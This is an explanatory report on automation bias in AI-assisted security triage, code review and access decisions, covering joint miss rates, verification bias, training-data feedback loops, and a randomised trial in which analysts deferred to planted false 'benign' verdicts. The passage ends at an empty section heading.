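# Automation bias and reduced human review of AI classifications in security and access decisions

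## What the classifiers decide and what human review adds

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated verdict without checking it enough, even when contrary evidence is available. Much of the early research was on pilots. It now also matters for analysts who sort reports of suspicious email, engineers who approve software changes, and managers who decide which employees can access which systems. In all of these jobs, an AI classifier (a model that sorts items into categories such as malicious or benign) may provide the first assessment, and sometimes the only one.

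Organisations automate these decisions mainly because of volume. In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) link automation in these centres (the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks) to the number and complexity of the alerts that analysts must handle. They also warn that more automation raises the risk of over-reliance, with analysts no longer looking for evidence that would test a verdict. An organisation whose analysts nearly always agree with the classifier can conclude either that they have stopped checking or that checking wastes their time. Many organisations draw the second conclusion and remove the review, but whether they lose anything by this depends on what the reviewer was adding.

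### Three settings

An employee receives an email, apparently from a supplier, asking for payments to go to a new bank account. She presses the "report phishing" button. A classifier reads the message and either closes her report or passes it to an analyst. If it wrongly labels the email benign, copies stay in other people's inboxes. Sorting incoming alerts or reports by whether and how urgently they need action is called triage. Vulnerability reports, in which an outsider claims to have found a security flaw in a product, need much the same sorting.

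In code review, the classifier labels a proposed change "safe to merge" or "hold". The change might be twelve lines in the function that checks whether a user has logged in. It may be dangerous because of something it leaves out or how it interacts with code elsewhere, and a flaw that gets merged stays in the product until somebody finds it.

Access decisions vary more. When a camera at a gate compares a visitor's face with the photograph on his badge, the guard has seconds to review the result. When a tool recommends whether an accountant who has changed departments should keep her right to approve payments, her manager may have a week. A developer who starts a software agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands itself) may face dozens of requests in an afternoon, such as one to delete a directory. This can lead to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes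 with approving many mostly harmless requests.

### Counting the errors

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails in a week and 50 of them are malicious. The base rate, the share of all reported emails that are malicious, is 5%. The classifier gives each email a score between 0 and 1, flags those that score at or above a threshold the organisation chooses, and clears the rest.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
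|---|---|---|
| Emails flagged | 85 | 198 |
| Malicious emails among them | 45 | 48 |
| False positives (harmless, flagged) | 40 | 150 |
| False negatives (malicious, cleared) | 5 | 2 |
| Recall (share of malicious emails caught) | 90% | 96% |
| Precision (share of flagged emails that are malicious) | 53% | 24% |

Lowering the threshold catches three more malicious emails but raises 110 more false alarms. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed email would do and how many analysts are on shift, neither of which is in the model.

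Accuracy is not very informative here. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels 955 of 1,000 emails correctly, but a program that cleared every email would label 950 correctly. The base rate also affects what analysts see. If a poster campaign brings in another 9,000 harmless emails of the same kind, recall stays at 90% but precision falls below 10%, because the same false alarm rate applies to far more harmless mail. Analysts opening flagged emails then find about nine false alarms for every real attack, even though the model has not changed.

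In the original week, the classifier cleared 915 emails, five of which were malicious, or one in 183. That low rate is the best argument against paying anyone to review the cleared emails, but it also makes them very hard to review well.

### Degrees of human review

The phrase "human in the loop" covers arrangements that have little in common. For the same week of email at a threshold of 0.5, they look like this:

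| Degree of review | What a person sees | Classifier errors a person can catch |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | All 1,000 emails, no verdicts | None arise; the person's own errors stand |
| A person decides after seeing the AI verdict | All 1,000 emails, each with its label | False positives and false negatives |
| A person sees only what the AI flags | 85 emails | False positives |
| A person audits a sample | A random selection of the 915 cleared emails | A few false negatives, with an estimate of the rest |
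| Nobody looks | Nothing | None |

An organisation can combine degrees of human review, for instance by reviewing every flagged email and auditing a sample of the cleared ones. The degree of review can also differ between policy and practice. A reviewer who approves each verdict within two seconds formally makes the decision after seeing the classifier's verdict, but in effect does not review it.

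Human review shrinks most when a person who used to see everything starts to see only what the AI flags. This happens with auto-closing, which means closing whatever the classifier labels benign without human review, and is called the "resolve-benign" protocol in Microsoft's study of phishing triage. No one then sees the five malicious emails in the cleared pile, though the change can look like a modest saving because people still handle every flagged item.

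A reviewer who sees every item may still miss some errors. Human review adds the most when it is independent, meaning that the classifier's errors do not make the reviewer's errors more likely. An analyst who reads the classifier's label before reading the email loses some of that independence.

### What counts as automation bias

The term "automation bias" developed in aviation research. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots in highly automated cockpits fly scenarios that included opportunities for error. They defined the bias as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A commission error is acting on a wrong automated verdict, as when an analyst notices that a sender's domain is one letter off but closes the report because the label says "benign", or blocks a genuine supplier because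 the classifier flagged its invoice. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when an analyst never opens the mail log that holds the attacker's other messages because no alert pointed to it.

A final report to NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*, describes an experiment in which eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flight task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these participants that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

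Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while those without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one participant followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84. It gained about eleven correct responses on events where the aid was right and lost about six where the aid was wrong. Average performance can therefore improve even as performance falls sharply on the cases the aid gets wrong. That may be a good tradeoff in a flight simulator with a fixed rate of faults, but it is a worse one in security, where an attacker can search for items that the classifier gets wrong.

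The participants also underrated the aid, estimating its accuracy at about 82% when it was 94%. They followed it anyway, so overestimating its accuracy cannot fully explain their reliance on it. They were students doing a simple task, so the rates do not carry over to trained analysts. Still, a security team that reports treating AI verdicts with caution may not do so in practice.

Skitka distinguishes two ways people make commission errors. They may never look for other information, or they may see it and discount it in favour of the automated source. Putting the evidence next to the verdict on a review screen helps with the first problem but may do nothing for the second.

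Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is a failure to monitor a system, usually because it has worked so far. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as they do at most security desks. Researchers disagree on how to distinguish the two. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice, which would exclude omission errors from automation bias. Mosier and Skitka's broader usage suits classifiers better, since an explicit "benign" label and the absence of an alert can let the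 same email through.

Following a good tool is often correct. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, use "misuse" for over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Judging whether reliance is excessive requires a benchmark, and the cost of checking provides a rough one. If reading one cleared email costs £5 of an analyst's time, the analyst recognises four in five of the malicious ones, and one email in 183 is malicious, the reading pays for itself only if a missed email costs more than about £1,140 on average. An organisation could reasonably skip the check for newsletters and insist on it for payment requests. Reliance becomes a bias when the analyst disregards evidence, such as a misspelt domain that raises the odds of a malicious email far above one in 183.

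Classifier bias, unlike automation bias, is a systematic error in the model, repeated across items of a certain kind. For example, a model may pass nearly every fraudulent invoice written in Polish because its training data held few of them. This error exists whether or not a person defers to the model. Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to defer, and it can let the model's systematic errors through a review that was supposed to stop them.

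Automation bias can occur only when a person reviews the classifier's output. If an organisation automatically closes items the classifier marks "benign", analysts never see those verdicts and so cannot defer to them. That leaves the classifier's uncorrected errors and the organisation's trust in the classifier. Training analysts to be more sceptical might help when they see every verdict, but it cannot help with emails that never reach them.

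### Why a reliable system makes its monitor worse

People recognized this difficulty in industrial control rooms well before anyone connected it with AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described process plants where automatic controls ran normal operation and a human operator watched for trouble. She observed that designers who regarded the operator as unreliable still left him the tasks they did not know how to automate, which tended to be the hard ones.

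Drawing on vigilance experiments, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The watching gets even worse after the system has performed acceptably for a long time. Very little happens in the pile of cleared emails, where only one in 183 is malicious. If the classifier improved until it missed only one malicious email in the week, the ratio would fall to one in 911. As the classifier improves, the reviewer has fewer malicious emails to find and less reason to expect any.

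In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge found two obvious ways of keeping operators attentive inadequate. Requiring them to keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Deliberately making the computer fail more often would lead operators to distrust it.

Operators can also lose skill under automation. They develop knowledge of a plant by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, and the less they use that knowledge, the harder it is to recall. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have. By inference, the same could happen in email triage. An analyst who spent years reading every reported email knows what ordinary supplier correspondence looks like. A colleague hired after auto-closing began has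 seen only flagged messages, about half of them attacks, and has had little practice at the judgment she would need if the classifier failed.

A person called in suddenly can't make up for this by working fast. Manual operators in some plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in at once decides on minimal information. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Training budgets, however, tend to shrink after a quiet year.

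Her most radical point is that the monitor has an "impossible task". If the computer is used because it decides better and faster than a person, the person has no basis for overruling it and can judge only whether its decisions seem broadly acceptable. This applies less fully to security classifiers than to plant controls. Her argument about speed assumes that designers can specify the decisions completely, but whether an email is fraudulent often depends on facts the model never received. An analyst can phone the supplier, an engineer can run the changed code, and a manager may know that the accountant is covering for someone on leave. Human review can add the most when the reviewer can bring in such information, and much less when a tired person rereads the text the model has just processed.

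*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the problem after thirty years through case studies in three domains. The ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Cloud computing had added a new one, in which cheap computing resources could lead to less dependable systems when developers bypassed company procedures.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort finding is directly relevant to review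 screens where "approve" takes one click and "reject" opens a form. The strength and duration of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

There is less evidence on loss of skill. Bengio and colleagues describe one clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. They do not say whether this means six percentage points or 6% of the earlier rate, which could be quite different losses. Some researchers fear that a wider decline of this sort would leave people unable to oversee AI systems in critical sectors, but Bengio and colleagues consider this highly speculative for now.

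## What theory predicts when a human check is removed

Basic probability can predict much of what an organisation loses when it stops reviewing cleared items. A hypothetical security team receives 1,000 alerts a day, 20 of them (2%) from real attacks. Its classifier has a recall of 90%, so it flags 18 of the attacks and misses two. It also clears 95% of the 980 benign alerts, which is 931. The cleared pile therefore holds 933 alerts, two of them attacks, and the flagged pile holds 67, of which 18 are attacks. These figures and the reviewers' catch rates below are invented, and only experiments can show what real analysts catch.

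### The joint miss rate

An attack gets past a reviewed classifier only if both the classifier and the reviewer miss it. The chance of that is:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(human misses, given that the AI missed)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any reviewer. People get the second factor wrong. It covers only the attacks that the AI missed, so a reviewer's record on all attacks may be a poor guide to it.

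If a classifier misses 10% of 20 daily attacks, two attacks a day get through without a human reviewer. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of attacks regardless of the classifier's label reduces the joint miss rate to 2% (10% × 20%), or 0.4 attacks a day. A deferential reviewer, who reads the "benign" label first and is inclined to believe it, catches only 50% of the attacks the classifier missed, so the joint miss rate is 5%, or one attack a day.

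Suppose a manager judges the deferential reviewer by her overall record. She sees all 20 attacks with their labels and misses one of the 18 flagged ones and one of the two cleared ones, so her miss rate is 10%. Multiplying that by the AI's own 10% miss rate gives an estimate that 1% of attacks, or 0.2 a day, get past both. The true figure is one a day, five times as high. The estimate is too low because her overall record mostly reflects attacks where following the label gave her the right answer.

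Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI model can still make laboratories safer as a second check. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, Radpour puts the chance that both miss one at 6% (20% × 30%), which assumes that their errors are independent. With the same accuracy figures, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if the AI catches everything the researcher misses, to 20%, if it catches none of it. Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to wrong AI output, and calls this the most dangerous regime, but the calculation leaves it out. The argument for leaving it out is that software does not get tired. That is plausible for a hazard someone overlooks on a night shift, but much less so for an attack that looks like ordinary traffic to both the person and the software.

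Hiding the classifier's label from the reviewer helps, but it does not guarantee that their errors are independent, because some attacks are hard for both to detect. Suppose half the attacks are crude and half are subtle. The classifier misses 2% of the crude ones and 18% of the subtle ones, or 10% overall. A reviewer working without labels misses 5% and 35%, or 20% overall. If their errors are independent within each type, both miss 0.1% of crude attacks and 6.3% of subtle ones, or 3.2% overall. At 20 attacks a day, that is 0.64 missed attacks a day instead of the 0.4 expected if their errors were independent across all attacks.

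Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, write the difference as a covariance:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the person. In the example it is 1.2 percentage points. It can be negative if the reviewer is best at the cases the machine handles worst, in which case she catches more of the machine's errors than would be expected from her overall catch rate.

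This equation assumes that the reviewer has not seen the machine's output. Strigini and colleagues were studying a tool that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays, and they doubted that readers would always judge the films before looking at the marks. So they built a second model that gives the reader one failure rate for films where the tool works and another for films where it fails. In their worked example, which uses hypothetical figures, readers miss 18% of easy cancers when the tool fails and 14% when it works. For difficult cancers, the rates are 90% and 40%. Making the tool ten times more reliable on the easy cases, which are nine-tenths of the total, lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those cases when the tool fails. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. By the same logic, a security vendor could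 raise its classifier's recall substantially and barely change how many attacks the classifier and analyst together miss.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same mathematics to software security and proposes a way to measure the dependence between the reviewer's errors and the model's. The team plants known flaws unrelated to the model under review, then divides the reviewer's miss rate on flaws the model missed by her miss rate on the planted ones. A ratio of one indicates independence. If the deferential reviewer misses 20% of planted attacks and 50% of the attacks the classifier cleared, her ratio is 2.5.

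The order in which people and AI work may matter more than the quality of the tool. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues this for safety engineering, using a calculation in which an engineer alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI model alone finds 65%. When the engineer reviews the AI's list, together they find only 68%, fewer than the engineer finds alone. The calculation assumes that the list narrows what the engineer considers, takes up most of the engineer's time, makes engineers doubt their own additions and encourages managers to shorten the schedule. When the engineer and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, they find 88%.

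That comparison favors separate work because it sets three engineers against one. With one engineer on each side, the same formulas give 84% and 68%. The paper also wrongly gives 74% as the AI score needed for reviewing the AI's list to do no harm; its formula gives about 84%. The assumed values, which Siddique describes as illustrative, imply that a reviewer finds fewer than one in ten of the hazards the AI missed. In Skitka's flight simulation, participants with an aid still caught about 59% of the events it failed to announce. The direction of the effect is credible, but its size could be far smaller than the paper predicts.

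### Deference that is not careless

How far an analyst should defer to the classifier depends on the odds that an alert is an attack. Those odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, before the classifier runs, and 2 to 931, or about 1 to 466, after it labels the alert benign. Suppose the analyst notices a login from a country where the company has no staff, and such logins are 100 times as common in attacks as in benign alerts. She should put the chance of an attack at about 67% if the alert has no label and about 18% if it is labeled benign.

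If the analyst only has to say whether this is an attack, she would be right to change her answer from yes to no. She would still be wrong to close the alert, because an 18% chance of an attack probably justifies another twenty minutes of work. The 18% also assumes that the classifier is as reliable on these logins as on everything else. If it clears all of them, including the attacks, its label carries no information and the chance is still 67%. The analyst cannot tell from the classifier's average recall whether it does this.

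A person's own evidence can also be strong enough to outweigh the verdict of a better system. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives an example in which the system is somewhat better than the person at telling signals from noise. The chance of a signal is 72% based on the system's verdict alone and 1% based on the person's observation alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, so the person should not defer to the system simply because it is usually better.

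Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, warn that "over-reliance" can misdescribe why operators miss events when a computer raises no alarm. Training based on the wrong diagnosis may leave some of the causes in place. If an analyst is weighing the classifier's label correctly given what she knows, her decisions could get worse if she is told to be more sceptical, but could improve if she is told which kinds of alert the classifier handles badly.

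### When review pays

The break-even loss of £1,140 for cleared emails came from a general rule. Reviewing a cleared item is worth the money if:

share of attacks among cleared items × chance the reviewer catches one × loss per attack > cost per review

Here, 2 of the 933 cases in the pile are attacks, or about 0.21%. If each review takes five minutes and costs $5, reviewing the whole pile takes about 78 hours of work and costs $4,665 each day. The independent reviewer catches an average of 1.6 attacks a day, so the reviews are worth their cost if a missed attack costs more than about $2,900 on average. The deferential reviewer catches an average of one, which raises the break-even loss to about $4,700.

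Automation bias therefore weakens the case for keeping reviewers. If a missed attack costs $4,000, the deferential reviewer loses the company $665 a day, which taken alone is a sound argument for removing her. But a manager could instead hide the label until she has recorded her own view. If that restored the 80% catch rate, her review would gain the company $1,735 a day.

The loss per attack is hard to estimate. Most missed attacks may cost nothing because another control stops them, while one in several thousand may cost millions. A team with a few quiet years of records will probably underestimate the average loss. The rule also leaves out the cost of harmless alerts that reviewers escalate by mistake, which reduces the net benefit of review.

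The rule also works for a subset of the cleared alerts. Suppose the classifier was unsure about 100 of them, and one of the two attacks is in that group. Independent review of those 100 breaks even at a loss of $625 per attack, while review of the other 833 needs about $5,200. However, it is hard to know where the misses are. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) treats this as a learning problem, in which a team has a fixed budget for human checks and does not know how reliable the AI is on each task. Its algorithm learns where checks are most needed and assigns them accordingly. For alerts, this would mean checking some of the kinds that the team believes are safe, since it could not otherwise discover that it was wrong.

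A serious objection to this arithmetic is that it treats the reviewer's attention as fixed. Bainbridge's argument about vigilance implies that reviewers are unlikely to sustain an 80% catch rate when only one alert in 467 matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who oversee AI agents.

A reviewer's attention may also depend on how accurate the classifier is. Suppose a better model raises recall to 95%, so that the cleared pile holds one attack a day. If the independent reviewer still catches 80%, 0.2 attacks a day get through. If she relaxes and her catch rate drops to 50%, 0.5 get through, which is more than the 0.4 with the worse model. Strigini and colleagues raised this possibility for X-ray readers, but noted that the tool's misses were already so rare that readers might not notice them becoming rarer.

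Supporters of auto-closing can therefore argue that nobody catches 80% for long, while supporters of review can reply that a 50% catch rate results from a bad screen or an excessive workload. The formula cannot settle this disagreement because the catch rate is one of its inputs.

### Misses that leave no record

When people stop reviewing the alerts that the classifier clears, the team also loses its way of finding out whether any of them were attacks. Its records now hold 67 flagged alerts, 18 of which analysts confirmed as attacks. The classifier flagged all 18, so its measured recall is 100%, and it would be 100% even if the classifier were missing half of all attacks.

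Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when doctors perform the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly on patients whose screening result was positive. Begg and Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients:

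| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. The correction assumes that patients in each row who had no biopsy have cancer at the same rate as those who did. Under that assumption, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of 57%.

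*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values, including precision, remain unbiased if the test result alone decides who gets checked. The security team can therefore correctly report that 27% of its flagged alerts are attacks, even though the recall it calculates from the same records is wrong. The measured share of benign alerts that the classifier clears is also wrong, but it is too low rather than too high, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes. On the team's records it would be zero, because every alert that an analyst has confirmed as benign is a false alarm. A manager would question that figure at once but could accept a recall of 100% as good news.

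Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had verification bias that the investigators did not recognise. Those studies are old, but they were run by people who measured test accuracy professionally, unlike most security teams.

Reviewers can correct the recall estimate by checking a few cleared items, but the corrected figure is very uncertain. In Cronin and Vickers' example, corrected recall is 77% if two of the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans find cancer, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do. If the security team reviewed a random tenth of its cleared alerts without error, the sample would contain no attack on about four days in five, and estimated recall on those days would be 100%. On a day when the sample contained one attack, the estimate would be about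 64%. True recall is 90% throughout, so a single day's sample is too small to estimate it reliably.

A supervisor may not learn from experience how good the machine is either. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a decision maker who finds out whether the machine was right only when she decides to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. Under some conditions, she keeps overruling the machine occasionally and never determines whether it is better than she is. She may also come to believe, wrongly, that it is better. Auto-closing alerts creates a similar gap, because the team learns the outcomes of only the alerts it investigates.

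### Cleared alerts as training data

Security teams retrain their classifiers, and the easiest source of labels is their own alert archive. If the archive records every auto-closed alert as "benign", a classifier that wrongly closes two attacks a day adds about 730 mislabeled attacks a year to the training data.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse what happens when a model's outputs become its later training data. In each round, m new examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model join the training set. They prove that if each newly trained model's bias differs from the bias in its training data by at most δ, the total amplification never exceeds (m + k)/m × δ, however many rounds there are. With 500 human labels and 500 model labels per round, the limit is twice δ. With 100 human labels and 900 model labels, it is ten times δ, and with no human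 labels the formula gives no limit.

This result offers little reassurance here because auto-closing violates one of the proof's assumptions, that the human-labelled examples are representative of all examples. Under auto-closing, analysts label only the flagged alerts, which contain none of the attacks the classifier misses, so the team's 67 human labels a day would do little to correct those misses. Labelling 67 randomly chosen alerts a day instead would help more, with a limit of about 15 times δ. Even then, the proof assumes that the mix of incoming examples stays the same, and attackers have good reason to change it.

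Taori and Hashimoto use a simple example to show how the drift begins. A dataset contains photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the images to tell them apart. A classifier that always picks the likelier label calls every new one a nurse, and adding those labels to the dataset raises its share of nurses. The same could happen with remote-access sessions that look alike, if a third of them were attacks. The classifier would label them all safe, and a later classifier trained on data that included those labels would learn an attack rate below one-third.

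In one experiment, on image classification, feedback remained stable, though retraining increased bias as it improved accuracy. In another, on labelling people's roles in photographs, feedback significantly amplified gender bias. A security team that tracked only accuracy could therefore see it improve without noticing that bias was growing. Recording whether each label came from a person or a model would at least let the team exclude the model's own labels from later training. Google researchers had a similar worry about machine translation, and began watermarking their system's output so that they could avoid training on it.

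A wrong verdict can also cause errors in other systems without any retraining. Suppose the classifier wrongly closes an alert about malware on an accountant's laptop. A separate access tool then checks whether the laptop has any open alerts, finds none, and lets it connect to the payment system. The second control fails because the first one did, so multiplying their separate miss rates would badly underestimate the risk that both fail.

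### One model in many organisations

Errors can spread between organisations if they buy the same classifier. The main theoretical work on this concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

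If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second usually gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own human evaluator instead, it would get a fresh opinion. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, provided the rankings meet a condition that Kleinberg and Raghavan set out. Under that condition and one other, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would be better off, with or without an unexpected shock, if both kept their evaluators.

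By contrast, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models.

Neither result transfers directly to security. Companies do not compete for alerts as they do for job applicants, so the mechanism behind the hiring result is missing. The older worry about monoculture, that one pathogen can destroy a whole crop, fits security better. Suppose 100 companies each have a classifier that misses 10% of attack types. If their misses are independent, a new type of attack gets past about ten of them and has practically no chance of getting past all 100. If they share one model, it has a 10% chance of getting past all 100. The average number of companies affected is ten in both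 cases. The difference matters if 100 simultaneous breaches do more than 100 times the harm of a single one, for instance because there are too few specialists to respond. It also matters if an attacker can buy the product and test attacks on it privately.

Buying from different vendors may not make checks independent. Ghanem points out that two companies can be independent technically, managerially and financially, yet license the same model or use models trained on the same public code. A central claim is that AI systems that write, defend and test software fail together, but Ghanem calls this a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured across all three roles. How much different models' errors overlap also has to be measured. Checks of another kind, such as deterministic code analysers or formal proofs, can restore independence, but only for the types of flaw they cover.

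Adding more AI reviewers does not solve the problem if an upstream fault misleads all of them. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates panels of three reviewers that decide by majority vote. The panels fail on 0.2% to 1.3% of unsafe tasks when there is no shared fault, and on 82% to 99.6% when there is one, such as a common error in the information the reviewers retrieve. If a retrieval fault were present in 5% of tasks, the overall failure rate would be about 5.5%, nearly all of it from that fault. A company that tested its panel only on tasks without the fault would measure a failure rate of 0.7%.

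### Scattered misses and blind spots

Two classifiers can both have a recall of 90% and pose very different risks. One has a 10% chance of missing any attack, whatever its type. The other always catches nine types of attack and always misses a tenth. On a day with 20 attacks spread evenly over the ten types, each classifier misses two on average.

| | Scattered misses | One blind spot |
|---|---|---|
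| Recall on an even mix of attacks | 90% | 90% |
| 50 variations on an attack that got through once | About 5 pass, 45 flagged | 50 pass, none flagged |
| Recall if half of all attacks become the tenth type | 90% | 50% |

The second row assumes that the first classifier has a new chance to detect each variation of an attack. Exact copies would usually receive the same score, so an attacker could repeat an attack that the first classifier missed, even though its misses are scattered. Against the second classifier, the attacker can also change the wording, the sender and the target, as long as the attack stays within the type it cannot detect.

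The missing records cause the most harm in the third row. If attackers learn what works and half of the 20 daily attacks become the tenth type, the classifier flags ten attacks a day instead of 18 (90% of 20). The team's records would show attacks falling by nearly half, and measured recall would still be 100%. A manager could reasonably take this as evidence that the company had become safer and needed fewer analysts.

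The break-even rule undervalues human review of such errors because it counts only the attack that the reviewer catches. That is all an analyst stops when she catches a scattered miss, but when she catches an attack from a blind spot, the team can also search for others like it and correct the classifier. Suppose two such attacks a day enter the cleared pile and the team fixes the blind spot after the first catch. An average of 0.25 attacks get through before that catch with the independent reviewer, and an average of one with the deferential reviewer. With no reviewer, about 730 get through in a year unless the team discovers the blind spot some other way. Even a reviewer who reads only a random tenth of the pile, and catches 80% of the attacks she reads, would let only about 12 through before her first catch, roughly six days' worth.

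A human reviewer can catch a type of attack that the classifier cannot recognise only if her own misses are scattered across attack types. If she cannot recognise that type either, perhaps because she learned the job from the classifier's verdicts, she will never catch it, even if she reviews every case.

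## Experiments with security analysts who see an AI verdict

Theory alone can't establish how often an analyst who has seen a "benign" label still catches an attack the classifier missed. Microsoft, which sells a classifier for phishing reports, has measured this most directly by testing its product with professional analysts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) found that analysts deferred heavily to false "benign" verdicts. He concluded that they should stop reviewing cleared emails altogether, but his data support that conclusion much less strongly than the finding.

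### How the trial worked

Bono randomly assigned 167 external security analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group triaged emails in random order and were not told about AI. Another 56 saw the AI classifier's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation of it. Their queue started with the emails classified as malicious. The remaining 59 had the same reordered queue but saw no verdicts and did not know that AI had sorted it.

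Each analyst worked through 25 emails from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The analyst could inspect screenshots, the message's code, a list of its links and safe copies of any attachments, then had to choose "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back. A correct answer earned four points on a malicious email and one point on a harmless one. Payment depended on each analyst's combined rank for speed and accuracy, and ranged from $35 for an honest attempt in the lower ranks to $85 for the top tenth.

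The classifier had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono planted some to test the analysts' trust. He took malicious emails the classifier had caught, changed the verdict to harmless, and attached an explanation that suited a harmless email of the same type. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 notice came with the explanation for a real one. He also planted false "malicious" verdicts on harmless emails. Every queue held one planted error of each kind, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts.

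This gave the classifier 80% recall and 80% precision in the trial, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. He also told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right.

### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

| Type of email | Analysts' answer | Saw verdicts | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
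| Malicious, correctly flagged | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

The last row measures automation bias most directly. Analysts who saw a false "benign" verdict on a malicious email missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for control analysts. Each person saw only one such email, so these rates come from roughly 26 misses among the 56 people who saw the verdict and nine among the 52 controls. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but a rough calculation puts its size anywhere between 12 and 46 percentage points.

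False "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect. Bono takes this, and the extra time analysts spent on malicious emails, as evidence that analysts were not accepting the classifier's alarms without checking them. That may be right, but the test was weak, since the same rough calculation is consistent with anything from 13 points less agreement with false alarms to 25 points more.

Some of the deference to "benign" verdicts was reasonable. Under the scoring rule, analysts should call an email malicious once they think the chance exceeds 20%. If 95% of "benign" verdicts are right, an email with that label has a 5% chance of being malicious, and analysts should overrule the verdict only if they find evidence nearly five times as likely to appear in a malicious email as in a harmless one. They were also paid for speed, which gave them a reason not to look for that evidence.

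The label may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups also saw the emails in a different order. Analysts with verdicts saw the wrongly cleared email among 19 harmless ones in the last 20 places, while control analysts could see it anywhere in a queue where one email in five was malicious. People tend to miss attacks more often when attacks are rare. In *Hacking The Human* (2018), an experiment on email security, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of messages. Bono's third group had the reordered queue without the labels, so its miss rate would help separate the two effects, but his table of error rates does not include that group.

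### Whether to close cleared emails unread

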